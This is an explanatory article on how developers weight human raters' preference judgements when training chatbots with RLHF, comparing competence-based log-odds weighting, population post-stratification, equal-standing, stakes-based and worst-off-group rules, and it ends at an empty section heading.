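# Weighting raters by demographics or by competence when combining preference judgements

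## Ratings, raters and weights

The large language model behind an AI chatbot first learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. People, called raters, then read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers use these judgements to train the model toward the kind of response that raters pick. The best-known version of this second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

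An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns several raters' judgements into one training signal. Because raters disagree, developers have to decide how much each rater's choice counts. They can weight raters so that the rater pool, the people whose judgements they collected, matches the target population, the people whose judgements the result should represent. They can also weight raters by competence, the probability that a rater gives the correct answer, assuming there is one. A third option is to keep the disagreement by modelling individual raters or predicting the distribution of their answers. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) surveyed landmark papers in the field and found that their reasons for such choices were often partial, implicit or missing.

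### What a preference dataset contains

The basic unit is a comparison, in which a rater sees one prompt with two candidate responses and picks the better one. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) write each record as a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$, a rejected response $y^-$ and the identity of the rater. Many datasets don't include the rater's identity. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

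Raters often supply more detail than training uses. Anthropic's early interface let them mark how strongly they preferred a response, but the company's researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest "as binary and of equal weight" (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

The PRISM dataset comes from an academic project that began at Oxford. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), 1,500 participants in 75 countries filled in a survey on their demographics and values, then held conversations in which they scored up to four responses on a hidden scale from 1 to 100. Researchers later turn these scores into pairwise comparisons. Four responses with different scores make six pairs, but two responses with the same score make none, so a rater who draws finer distinctions ends up with more comparisons. Sana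 and colleagues got 57,750 pairs from 1,394 raters this way.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare Community Alignment, the dataset they collected at Meta, with PRISM and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH). Their count for PRISM is lower than the number of pairs one can extract from its scores.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
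|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per rater | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Rater-level data | no | yes | yes |

In HH and PRISM, only one person judged each prompt, so there are no votes to count on any single item. The data still contain disagreements between people who judged similar prompts, and training resolves these without anyone having chosen a voting rule.

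*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many preference judgements come from very few people, some of them inside the developer's own organisation. Some pools are larger. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) counts 189 raters for the MultiPref dataset and roughly 1,000 for HelpSteer2. Few public datasets include raters' demographic details, so most cannot be weighted by group.

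No weighting can help when neither response in a pair expresses what a rater wants, because their choice cannot show that preference. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models generate sets of four responses to everyday prompts, and on average only 15% of the sets included a response that leaned toward traditional values.

### From a choice to a training loss

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a rater preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two scores:

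$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training makes the raters' choices more probable by lowering the loss $\ell = -\log P$. When the two responses have equal scores, the rater's choice has probability 50% and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Developers then use the finished reward model to score the chatbot's responses and train it toward higher scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the same kind of loss, without a separate reward model. It replaces $r$ with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the chatbot to its probability under a frozen reference copy.

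Nothing in $\ell$ depends on who the rater is. A weight enters afterwards, when training adds up the losses from all the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j w_j\,\ell_j$$

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives this general form and suggests smaller weights for inconsistent raters, but the formula is the same whatever the reason for weighting. A comparison with weight 2 affects training as much as two identical copies would, and one with weight 0 has no effect.

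### Counting comparisons or counting people

Setting every weight to 1 looks like treating everybody equally. What it treats equally is comparisons. Let $N_i$ be the number of comparisons from rater $i$, $N$ the total, and $L_i$ the average loss on that rater's comparisons. Then the plain average over the dataset is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \ell_j = \sum_i \frac{N_i}{N}\,L_i$$

so each rater's influence is simply their share of the work.

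Suppose two raters compare blunt replies with gentle ones. One always prefers the blunt reply and judges 900 comparisons, while the other always prefers the gentle reply and judges 100. A reward model that fits these data well will give the blunt reply a 90% chance of being preferred, even though the two raters are evenly split, because one of them judged nine times as many comparisons.

Real pools can be about this lopsided. When Anthropic reviewed its crowdworkers, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. Zhang and colleagues count 115 raters. The two figures probably come from different stages of the project, but if they described the same pool, each of the 20 would have about 19 times the influence of each of the other 95.

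The remedy is to divide each rater's total loss by the number of comparisons they supplied. Sana and colleagues do this, and then multiply by a rater weight $w_i$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i\,\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j\,:\,r_j=i}\ell_j$$

If every $w_i$ is 1, each rater has the same total influence, an arrangement described as "one person, one voice". This is like sampling a rater first, then sampling one of that rater's comparisons. In the blunt-or-gentle case, the fitted probability then falls from 90% to 50%. The formula also separates two decisions that are easy to confuse. Dividing by $N_i$ removes the effect of workload, while $w_i$ lets a developer deliberately count one person more than another, for reasons such as post-stratification (weighting by a group's population share divided by its pool share) or competence.

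Another option is to even out the raters' workload in advance. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) collected new data partly to control each rater's influence, because the earlier project it built on had not required the same number of labels from each rater.

Dividing by $N_i$ makes each comparison from a rater who judged five count 20 times as much as one from a rater who judged 100, so a single careless click by an occasional rater can matter quite a lot. It also requires rater identities, which the public HH data lack. And it doesn't change who is in the pool, so giving equal weight to 115 unrepresentative people still produces an unrepresentative result.

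It is hard to tell from Sana and colleagues' experiments how much dividing by $N_i$ changes a trained model. Their baseline counts every pair equally, while their reweighted version both divides by $N_i$ and adjusts for demographics, so comparing the two cannot separate the effects.

### Hard labels and soft labels

When several raters have judged the same comparison, their votes can be used in training as either a hard label or a soft label. A hard label is the winning answer, with the losing votes discarded. A soft label is the share of raters, weighted or unweighted, who prefer each answer. If seven out of ten raters prefer X, the hard label is X and the unweighted soft label is 0.7 for X.

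The soft label is closer to the raw data than it may seem. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) sets out the standard way of using one in DPO. With $\hat p$ for the share behind X and $h$ for the score gap in X's favour, the loss is

$$-\hat p\,\log\sigma(h) - (1-\hat p)\,\log\sigma(-h)$$

Averaging the ordinary losses over ten separate records of the same comparison, seven for X and three for Y, gives exactly this expression with $\hat p = 0.7$. The same holds with weights if $\hat p$ is the weighted share. So a developer who enters each rater's vote as a separate record is already using soft labels. Taking a majority vote first adds a step and discards information about how the votes split.

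How much information majority voting discards depends on whether the same raters are repeatedly outvoted. If three raters out of ten choose Y on every one of 100 comparisons, the soft labels give Y 30% each time, but the hard labels never contain Y. Those hard labels are identical to the ones a unanimous pool would produce. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) relays a similar complaint from earlier research, that majority voting always drops the less popular opinions and, because the dropping isn't random, moves the estimated average away from the population's true average.

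Coyne argues that a binary result from majority voting can be appropriate when there is a fact to find, since the majority of a group of reasonably accurate people is more likely to be right than any one of them. The share of raters who chose each answer is better for estimating what a community thinks, because the aim is to measure the spread of opinion.

Any change in the weights of raters who disagree shifts a soft label slightly, but it changes a hard label only if it moves the weighted vote past 50%, which reverses the label. The choice of weights therefore matters most when votes are close.

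### Minority views and demographic minorities

In vote counting, a minority view is an answer that fewer than half the raters give, whoever those raters are. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) studied the labels that the fewest raters chose in two datasets of sexist posts, and they state in a footnote that they make no claims about minority raters or their protected attributes. A minority view is not necessarily a mistake, since an expert who reviewed 100 disputed posts from one of the datasets found that 69% of the disagreements reflected a defensible reading of the post.

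The two ideas overlap only when group membership predicts answers, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of ratings of hateful, toxic or offensive English text. Their statistical models gave each rater a personal baseline, to allow for some people being harsher than others. With these baselines, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself in two of the datasets. An earlier analysis of one of those two had found demographic effects, and Maurer and colleagues suspect that the baselines explain the difference.

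Raters' characteristics did matter in combination with particular content. In one dataset, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. In another, women seemed to rate slurs about prostitution more severely. The researchers attributed much of the variation to individual differences on certain items. Their threshold for a clear effect was strict, and rating offensiveness differs from choosing between two chatbot responses, so these findings are only suggestive for preference data.

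*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to the preference task. Its 550 raters chose between two possible actions in everyday scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. Their overall tendency to favour actions that showed a given trait was similar across demographic groups, but two groups with the same average tendency could still favour opposite actions in particular scenarios.

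Variation within groups is also large. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found every broad combination of values well represented in each country. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, warns against the ecological fallacy of inferring an individual's answers from a group's average. A rater from a small group may well side with the majority, and plenty of dissent comes from members of the largest group.

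### Ten raters and a tie

In an invented example that shows the effect of different weights, a pool has ten raters, eight from group A and two from group B. The target population is 60% A and 40% B, so group B is underrepresented in the pool. All ten raters judge the same 100 comparisons. The two groups share an answer on 80 of these and hold opposite answers on the other 20. Every rater gives their own group's answer 90% of the time, so all ten are equally consistent. Because they all judge the same number of comparisons, dividing by $N_i$ changes nothing.

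The groups are much tidier than real ones, but Maurer and colleagues' results do suggest this kind of pattern, with broad agreement overall and a sharp split on certain items.

Then comes one further comparison, outside the hundred. Group A splits, with five raters for response X and three for response Y. Both B raters choose Y. With equal weights the count is

$$\text{X}: 5 \qquad\qquad \text{Y}: 3 + 2 = 5$$

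which is a tie. The soft label is 0.5, and a hard label would need a coin toss. Strictly speaking there is no minority view here, since neither answer has fewer than half the votes, and most of Y's supporters belong to the larger group.

Any unequal weighting of A and B now breaks the tie. Weighting the raters to match the population favours Y, while weighting them by how often they agree with the rest of the pool, a common stand-in for competence, favours X.

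## Which aggregation rule each justification implies

How to break the tie between X and Y depends on what the ten votes are for. If one response really is better and the raters are trying to identify it, their reliability matters but their group membership doesn't. A developer who wants to know what a population thinks needs to consider group membership and can mostly ignore reliability. Other reasons for collecting votes, such as fairness or protecting people whom a chatbot's answers could harm, lead to other weights, and some lead to no fixed weights.

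### A correct answer to find

Suppose the prompt asks for the safe dose of a drug and only one of the responses has it right. Rater $i$ picks the correct response with probability $p_i$, their competence. Before any votes come in, X and Y are equally likely to be correct. If X is correct, everyone who chose X was right and everyone who chose Y was wrong. So long as the raters err independently of each other, their probabilities multiply:

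$$P(\text{votes}\mid \text{X correct}) = \prod_{i\text{ chose X}} p_i \prod_{i\text{ chose Y}} (1-p_i)$$

If Y is correct, $p_i$ and $1-p_i$ swap places. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the votes favour X. Taking its logarithm turns the products into sums:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{votes}\mid \text{X correct})}{P(\text{votes}\mid \text{Y correct})} = \sum_{i\text{ chose X}} \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} - \sum_{i\text{ chose Y}} \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

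This is a weighted vote in which rater $i$ has weight $w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. X is more likely to be correct whenever the total is positive. No other rule can be right more often, because this one picks the more probable answer for every pattern of votes. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) credits the rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) presents the same theorem.

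With natural logarithms, a rater who is guessing ($p = 0.5$) gets a weight of 0, one at 0.6 gets 0.41, and one at 0.9 gets 2.20. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so a vote for X from someone who is usually wrong counts as evidence for Y.

Take three raters with competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. A simple majority is right if all three are right, if the best rater and one of the others are right, or if the two weaker raters are right and the best one is wrong:

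$$0.9(0.6)^2 + 2(0.9)(0.6)(0.4) + 0.1(0.6)^2 = 0.324 + 0.432 + 0.036 = 0.792$$

Under the weighted rule, the two weaker raters have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can never outvote the best rater, whose weight is 2.20. The rule therefore always follows the best rater and is right 90% of the time. Giving all three an equal vote lowers accuracy by almost 11 percentage points.

Weaker raters can improve a weighted vote. In Shapley and Grofman's example, two raters have a competence of 0.9 and three have 0.6. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, one of the best raters alone 90%, and the weighted vote 92.7%. When the two strong raters disagree, their weights cancel and the other three decide the vote.

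A rater's weight depends only on their own competence, but its effect on the result also depends on the other raters. With competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best rule is to follow the third rater alone. If the first rater improves to 0.65, the best rule becomes a simple majority.

Weighting gains little when there are plenty of good raters. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) notes that 13 raters with a competence of 0.8 are right more than 99% of the time by simple majority, which leaves little room for improvement. Weighting can help more when many raters are poor, because it takes about 40 raters at 0.6, voting by majority, to be right as often as one rater at 0.9.

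The weighted total also shows how confident to be in the winner. Suppose ten raters each have a competence of 0.7 and split seven to three for X. The three Y votes cancel three of the X votes, and the remaining four raise the probability that X is correct to about 97%. The soft label, which is the vote share, is only 0.7. If the question has a correct answer, training on the soft label understates the evidence for X, which strengthens Coyne's case for hard labels on factual questions.

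### What the log-odds rule takes for granted

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If two raters who are each right 60% of the time look up the answer on the same website, their combined weight should be 0.41 rather than 0.81. Shapley and Grofman give an extreme case with three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If all three agree, their answer must be wrong. For milder cases, they suggest grouping voters who tend to err together into blocs, having each bloc settle on one answer, and then applying the log-odds weights to the blocs.

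A shared prejudice can also push most raters below 0.5. Estlund (2009) points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that people with systematically racist or sexist views could easily do worse than a coin flip on questions about race or sex. Adding more such people makes a majority more likely to be wrong. Even above 0.5, adding raters helps less than one might think. If 1,000 people are each right 51% of the time, the probability that their majority is right is about 73%, although Estlund describes it as almost certain.

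The rule also requires developers to know each rater's competence. If they estimate it from a short test, a rater who passed every item would get an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich show that no rule is best in every case once competences have to be estimated.

The assumption that X and Y are equally likely beforehand is easier to relax. If X has a prior probability of $\pi$, one adds $\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$ to the total and leaves the raters' weights unchanged. The derivation also uses the same $p_i$ for a rater whichever answer is correct. That is reasonable for comparisons shown in random order, but not for labels such as "harmful". A rater who flags everything is always right about harmful responses and always wrong about harmless ones, so a single $p_i$ can't describe their accuracy.

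In the ten-rater pool, nothing suggests that group A is better than group B at finding correct answers. If all ten raters are equally competent, the log-odds rule leaves the vote at five against five. Weights based on agreement broke the tie in favour of X only because group A is larger.

### The developer's own standard

Some developers want raters to choose as the developer would, given time to read everything, rather than to identify a fact or represent public opinion. Coyne calls this the extension model and finds it in OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". The log-odds derivation still applies if the correct answer is whatever the developer would have picked and $p_i$ is how often rater $i$ picks the same.

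OpenAI's team used a soft cut-off, turning away prospective raters who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. This is reasonable for hiring if better raters are easy to find, but the derivation doesn't support applying a sharp cut-off to votes already collected. A rater at 74% gets a weight of 1.05 and one at 76% gets 1.15, so their votes should count almost equally.

Coyne considers complaints about an unrepresentative pool misplaced here, since the pool is meant to represent only the developer. One can still object that a company shouldn't settle the matter alone, but that objection is to the developer's aim, and changing the weights without changing the aim wouldn't answer it.

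### A population's opinion

A developer may instead want to know what share of a population would prefer X. Each rater then stands in for people who never saw the comparison, so a rater's weight should be one divided by their chance of entering the pool. Someone with a one in 1,000 chance stands for 1,000 people, and someone with a one in 4,000 chance stands for 4,000. Developers rarely know this chance, so they usually estimate it from group shares, as in post-stratification.

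In the ten-rater pool, group A makes up 80% of the raters and 60% of the population, so each A rater gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Each B rater gets 0.4/0.2 = 2. X has a weighted total of 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 and Y has 3 × 0.75 + 2 × 2 = 6.25, so the soft label for X is 0.375. The developer wanted to estimate this share, so there is no reason to round it to a hard label.

When the aim is to estimate what people prefer, accuracy is not a reason to give a rater extra weight. A rater who prefers the gentler reply isn't mistaken, so there is no probability of being correct to put into the log-odds formula. Giving more weight to raters who did well on a test would tilt the estimate toward the opinions of people who do well on tests.

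Careless clicks, by contrast, don't reflect the rater's preference, so developers can reasonably drop them. But if carelessness is more common in some groups than in others, dropping those votes changes the make-up of the pool, and the weights then have to correct for that as well.

Competence does matter if the developer asks raters to predict other people's views. One of Coyne's examples, "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", has a correct answer that some people are better at guessing. Shapley and Grofman similarly say that, even when no choice is independently correct, one could define "correct" as whatever the majority of an infinitely large electorate would choose.

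That definition gives strange results if raters are reporting their own preferences. On the 20 comparisons where groups A and B hold opposite answers, 58% of the population would give A's answer, so A's answer is "correct". A rater from group B gives that answer only 10% of the time and gets a weight of −2.20, so each B vote for Y counts in favour of X. This is a sound way to predict the majority's view, because B's answer is a good clue to what A thinks, but it makes no sense as a way of including B's opinion.

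### Equal standing

Another reason for asking people is that they are entitled to a say, whether or not their vote is informative about anyone else. Coyne describes this as raters having authority because of who they are rather than what they know. The obvious rule is one voice each, so $w_i = 1$ after dividing by the number of comparisons. But this rule treats only people in the pool equally, and everyone outside it has no voice. The principle therefore applies to how developers choose raters as well as how they count votes.

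In *Equality, Democracy, and the Right to Vote*, Stone argues that random selection is the right way to distribute a good when people have equal claims to it and there isn't enough for everyone. A place in a rater pool fits that description fairly well. In *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, Saunders (2010) likewise defines political equality as equal influence or an equal chance of it.

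Selection by lot implements this idea more directly than weighting does. Post-stratification makes each B rater in the ten-rater pool count 2.67 times as much as each A rater. This corrects the groups' shares but gives individual raters unequal votes. Under a lottery, everyone in the population is equally likely to be selected, and everyone selected has an equal vote.

Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss a policy question, already work roughly this way. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) report in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* that several political theorists see the equal chance of selection as a central advantage of the method. Equal chances needn't conflict with balanced groups. For example, half the seats could go to random women and half to random men, as described in Equality by Lot's *Paper* (2019), a post on a blog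 about selection by lot. Without a step like this, about 15% of random draws for the Irish citizens' assembly would have produced at most 45 women and at least 54 men.

Organisers typically invite thousands of people, but some groups, such as college graduates, accept more often than others. To get a representative panel, organisers must then give volunteers from underrepresented groups a higher chance of selection.

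Flanigan and colleagues looked at ten real assemblies and found that a widely used selection method made this inequality much worse than necessary. In the largest, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%, but the method gave some of them a chance of at most 0.03%. Their algorithm raised the lowest chance to 2.6% while meeting the same quotas. Rater pools have the same problem, since they also consist of volunteers. Choosing among them by lottery is fairer than first come, first served, but it still excludes everyone who didn't volunteer.

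Equal standing doesn't settle whether to use hard or soft labels. Saunders describes lottery voting, in which everyone votes and one randomly drawn vote decides. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so an option with minority support sometimes wins. A developer could do the same by labelling each comparison with one random rater's choice. Averaged over many draws, the training loss would equal the soft-label loss. Datasets with one rater per prompt, such as HH and PRISM, come close to this by accident, although their raters weren't a random sample of the public.

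Coyne notes one defence of majority rule, that people often accept being outvoted when there are many votes and they can expect to win some. Saunders objects that this fails for a permanent minority, whose members effectively have no influence. In the ten-rater pool, group B would lose nearly all of the 20 split comparisons under majority voting, so hard labels fit the equal-standing justification poorly there.

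Coyne adds two conditions for raters to have any authority, and few rater pools meet both. The raters must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the developer must have agreed to be bound by their decisions.

### What people stand to lose

Giving each person one vote can seem unfair when a decision affects some people far more than others. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that each person's power should be proportional to their stake, meaning how much difference the options make to their interests. Under this rule, people get equal votes when a decision affects them about equally, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey think most general elections do.

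They support the idea with a short theorem. Let $I_i(x)$ measure how well person $i$'s interests fare under option $x$, and let $f$ be an increasing function that flattens out, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. In a vote between $x$ and $y$, person $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \big|f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))\big|$$

If everyone votes for the option that serves their own interests, $x$ wins when its supporters' total gain, measured by $f$, exceeds its opponents' total loss. This is equivalent to $\sum_i f(I_i(x)) > \sum_i f(I_i(y))$, so the weighted vote always picks the option with the higher total.

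For example, suppose an option moves two people from 10 to 12 and a third from 4 to 1. Adding the raw changes gives the supporters a total gain of 4 and the opponent a loss of 3, so the option passes. If $f$ is the square root, the supporters gain about 0.6 in total and the opponent loses 1, so the option fails.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that one can often tell how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option they would prefer. This is their reply to the objection that anyone who could measure stakes this precisely wouldn't need a vote.

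In the ten-rater pool, suppose the extra comparison is about how a chatbot should describe a disability that is common in group B, and that the choice matters three times as much to B's members as to A's. Group B is 40% of the population, but its share of the influence becomes

$$\frac{0.4 \times 3}{0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1} \approx 67\%$$

Combined with the population weights, this gives Y about 79% of the vote. An affected group can therefore legitimately count for more than its population share, which correcting for unequal inclusion would not justify.

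These weights depend on both the rater and the comparison, so the same B raters would get no extra weight on a prompt about pasta. Angell and Huseby (2020) illustrate why in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, using three people and three decisions. Each decision matters enormously to a different person and very little to the other two. The affected person votes yes and the others vote no. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. With votes weighted by stakes, all three pass, so each person gets their way on the decision that matters most to them.

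Angell and Huseby would weight votes only by how much a decision affects each person, without Brighouse and Fleurbaey's adjustment for social justice. They also reject Goodin and Tanasoca's proposal to give everyone the same total voting power to spread over the decisions that affect them. Goodin and Tanasoca's proposal would be fairly easy to use in training, because dividing by $N_i$ already gives each rater a fixed total and spreads it evenly. A developer could let raters spread it unevenly instead.

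The main difficulty is measuring stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that strong feelings about an issue aren't enough to give someone a stake in it, so neither PRISM's 1 to 100 scores nor a "strongly prefer" button measures stakes. They also think people with no stake should have no vote, which is a problem for preference data because a crowdworker who compares two answers about asylum law usually has no stake in either. The principle requires the people affected to be raters, with suitable representatives for those who can't, such as young children.

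### The worst-off group and reasonable disagreement

A developer might instead want to avoid serving any group badly, and so minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Coyne cites Ramesh and colleagues (2024), who take this approach. The approach implies no fixed weights, because which group has the highest loss depends on the data and the state of the model.

Suppose a reward model must assign one probability that a blunt reply beats a gentle one. If 90% of group A and 10% of group B prefer the blunt reply, a probability of 50% minimizes the higher of the two groups' losses. This amounts to weighting the groups equally, whatever their sizes. If 60% of B prefer the blunt reply instead, the best probability is 60%, which matches B's split and so gives B all the weight. This happens because disagreement within a group can keep its loss high even when the model matches its split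 exactly. At 60%, B's loss is 0.67, while A's is only 0.55.

Coyne argues that when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, developers shouldn't treat votes as evidence of a correct answer. Estlund requires the justification for a political decision to be acceptable to every qualified point of view, meaning every view except those that are, for instance, crazy or vicious. Under such a test, a single qualified objection can work as a veto, however few people hold it, and no set of weights can reproduce that.

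For a chatbot, the test might favour a response that lays out the competing positions, or a dataset that marks both responses as acceptable. A soft label of 0.5 records this poorly, because raters who were guessing or didn't care could produce the same number. The developer would need to collect reasons as well as votes, and someone would still have to decide which objections count as reasonable.

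### Does knowing better earn a larger say?

The log-odds rule gives a rater who is right with probability 0.9 more than five times the weight of one who is right with probability 0.6. In his best-known argument, Estlund warns against concluding that the better rater is entitled to a bigger say. He calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

The argument allows that some people know more than others. Patients usually follow their doctor's advice, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund holds that this basis must be acceptable to all qualified points of view.

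Claims of moral or political expertise tend to fail this test. Even if one religion is true and its followers know best about some matters, people who reasonably doubt the religion have no reason to accept its followers as rulers. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan at Cato Unbound (2006), an online magazine, Estlund applied the same reasoning to giving economists or college graduates extra votes. Some reasonable citizens could doubt that these people know best, and he considered that enough to defeat the justification.

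In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund granted that some people can have a satisfactory claim to be boss, but not on the ground that they know best. Caplan replied, also at Cato Unbound (2006), that "because I know best" seems a far better reason than "because there are more of us". The philosopher Mulligan argues that Estlund's objection would also rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement.

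Estlund defends democracy on the grounds that it does better than chance at reaching good decisions, in a way that all qualified points of view can accept. He compares it to a jury, whose verdict has moral force even when mistaken, partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. He adds that if only fairness mattered, society could replace elections with coin flips, which give everyone equal influence because nobody has any. Whether this argument answers Mulligan depends on what counts as a reasonable objection. It shows at most that competence alone doesn't justify extra say, not that equal weights are right.

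Another reply, which draws on Coyne's distinction between evidence and authority, applies specifically to raters. A developer who asks ten people about a drug dose is treating their answers as evidence, like a patient who consults several doctors and listens most to the best one, and isn't putting any of them in charge. Brighouse and Fleurbaey generally reject extra votes for experts, because knowledge gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. But they make a similar exception, accepting that more informed people might have more power if everyone shares the same interests and differs only in information.

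This reply works for drug doses but is much weaker for questions of value, where it only changes who needs the justification. If raters are merely witnesses, the developer decides how a chatbot used by millions should talk about abortion, and Estlund's question applies to the developer. Coyne warns of companies that say they have deferred to their raters while keeping control through hiring, instructions and overrides, which makes responsibility appear to move to the raters when it hasn't. A chatbot doesn't coerce people as a government does, and users can often switch to another one, so the developer faces a lower standard of justification, though the reduction is smaller for a system that people can't easily avoid.

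### Datasets that mix facts and values

Preference datasets rarely separate the two kinds of question. Coyne would treat the accuracy of a dosage as a factual matter, the offensiveness of song lyrics as a matter of community standards, and a cheerful or neutral tone as mostly the developer's choice. Coyne also considers whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, but whether the chatbot should take a stance is a political decision, so Coyne recommends giving a representative group the authority to make it.

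If a developer measures competence on factual items and then applies one weight per rater to the whole dataset, the rater at 0.9 also gets five times the influence of the rater at 0.6 on questions of tone, politics and taste. The derivation doesn't justify that extra influence. Applying population weights to everything has the opposite fault, since a representative sample's preference for a drug dose doesn't make the dose safer.

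Sorting the prompts into two groups helps only partly, because a single comparison can mix both kinds of question. One response may give the correct dose in a condescending tone, while the other is warm but gives the wrong dose. A vote for either doesn't show how the rater judged accuracy and tone separately. Coyne recommends asking about such qualities separately and giving each its own selection of raters, instructions and aggregation rule. The developer then has to decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to tone, which is another question of value. Coyne acknowledges this and points out that training on a single overall preference makes the same trade-off implicitly.

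Unclear instructions add to the problem because raters may end up answering different questions, and no aggregation rule can then recover a single answer from their votes. InstructGPT's raters, for example, had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne notes that they could have taken this to mean company policy, community standards or their own view.

A developer who can't separate factual questions from value questions has to risk one of two mistakes. Using population weights on factual questions reduces accuracy, but the developer can detect the loss with gold items, whose answers the developer fixed in advance. Competence weights on value questions change whose values the model learns, which the developer can't detect with gold items. This is a good reason to use competence weights only on items with answers that someone can check.

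### The rules side by side

| Justification | Quantity sought | Rule | Data needed | Sign that it does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a correct answer | Probability that X is correct | Weight votes by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Each rater's competence on this kind of item, and whether raters err together | Informed raters still disagree after seeing the same evidence |
| The developer sets the standard | The developer's own choice | Same formula, with $p$ as agreement with the developer | Items the developer has labelled | The developer tells the public that raters decide |
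| Report a population's opinion | Share of the population that prefers X | Weight by one over the chance of inclusion; use soft labels | Each group's share of the pool and of the population | The question has an answer that someone can check |
| Equal standing | A decision on which everyone has an equal chance of influence | Select raters by lot; one voice each | A list of the population, and rater identities | Raters are self-selected, or the developer removes those who disagree |
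| What people stand to lose | The option that best serves the interests affected | Weight by stakes, separately for each comparison | Whom the choice affects, and how much | Raters have nothing at stake, or all have about the same |
| Protect the worst-off group | Lowest possible loss for the group with the highest loss | No fixed weights; they follow the worst-served group | Group membership and each group's loss | The group's loss is high because its members disagree with each other |
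| Respect reasonable disagreement | Responses that no reasonable view rules out | No weights; keep every defensible answer | Raters' reasons as well as their votes | One of the answers is demonstrably false |

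## Weighting raters to match a population

A developer who wants to estimate a population's opinion can control who joins the rater pool or weight the votes of those who join. Survey researchers routinely do both, and their methods carry over to preference data fairly easily. These methods help only when a rater's group helps predict their answers.

### Quotas and stratified samples

A quota sets how many raters to recruit from each group. If the population is 60% group A and 40% group B, a developer with money for ten raters would recruit six from A and four from B, and could then give everyone the same weight. In stratified sampling, the developer also draws people at random within each group. With quotas alone, the recruits are usually whoever in each group volunteers first.

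Proportional shares don't always give the most precise estimate. Neyman allocation (1934) minimises the error for a fixed number of raters by making each group's sample proportional to its population share times the standard deviation of its answers. A divided group therefore needs more raters than a group of the same size that mostly agrees. If A splits evenly on a comparison while 90% of B agree, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, and the best panel of ten has seven A raters and three B raters. The developer then has to weight the votes to restore the population shares of 60% and 40%. The best split also differs from one comparison to the next, so proportional shares are a sensible default for a whole dataset.

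Some researchers recruit more people from small groups than those groups' share of the population would call for, so that they can study each group separately. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each of 22 demographic groups in the UK and the US. All three work for Prolific, the online platform that supplied the participants.

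For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used quotas to recruit UK and US samples matched to simplified census data on age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries. The two national samples still differed somewhat from recent census figures, and the pool as a whole leaned white, Western and educated. Because everyone in the pool spoke English, no later weighting can bring in the views of people who don't.

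### Post-stratification and its cost

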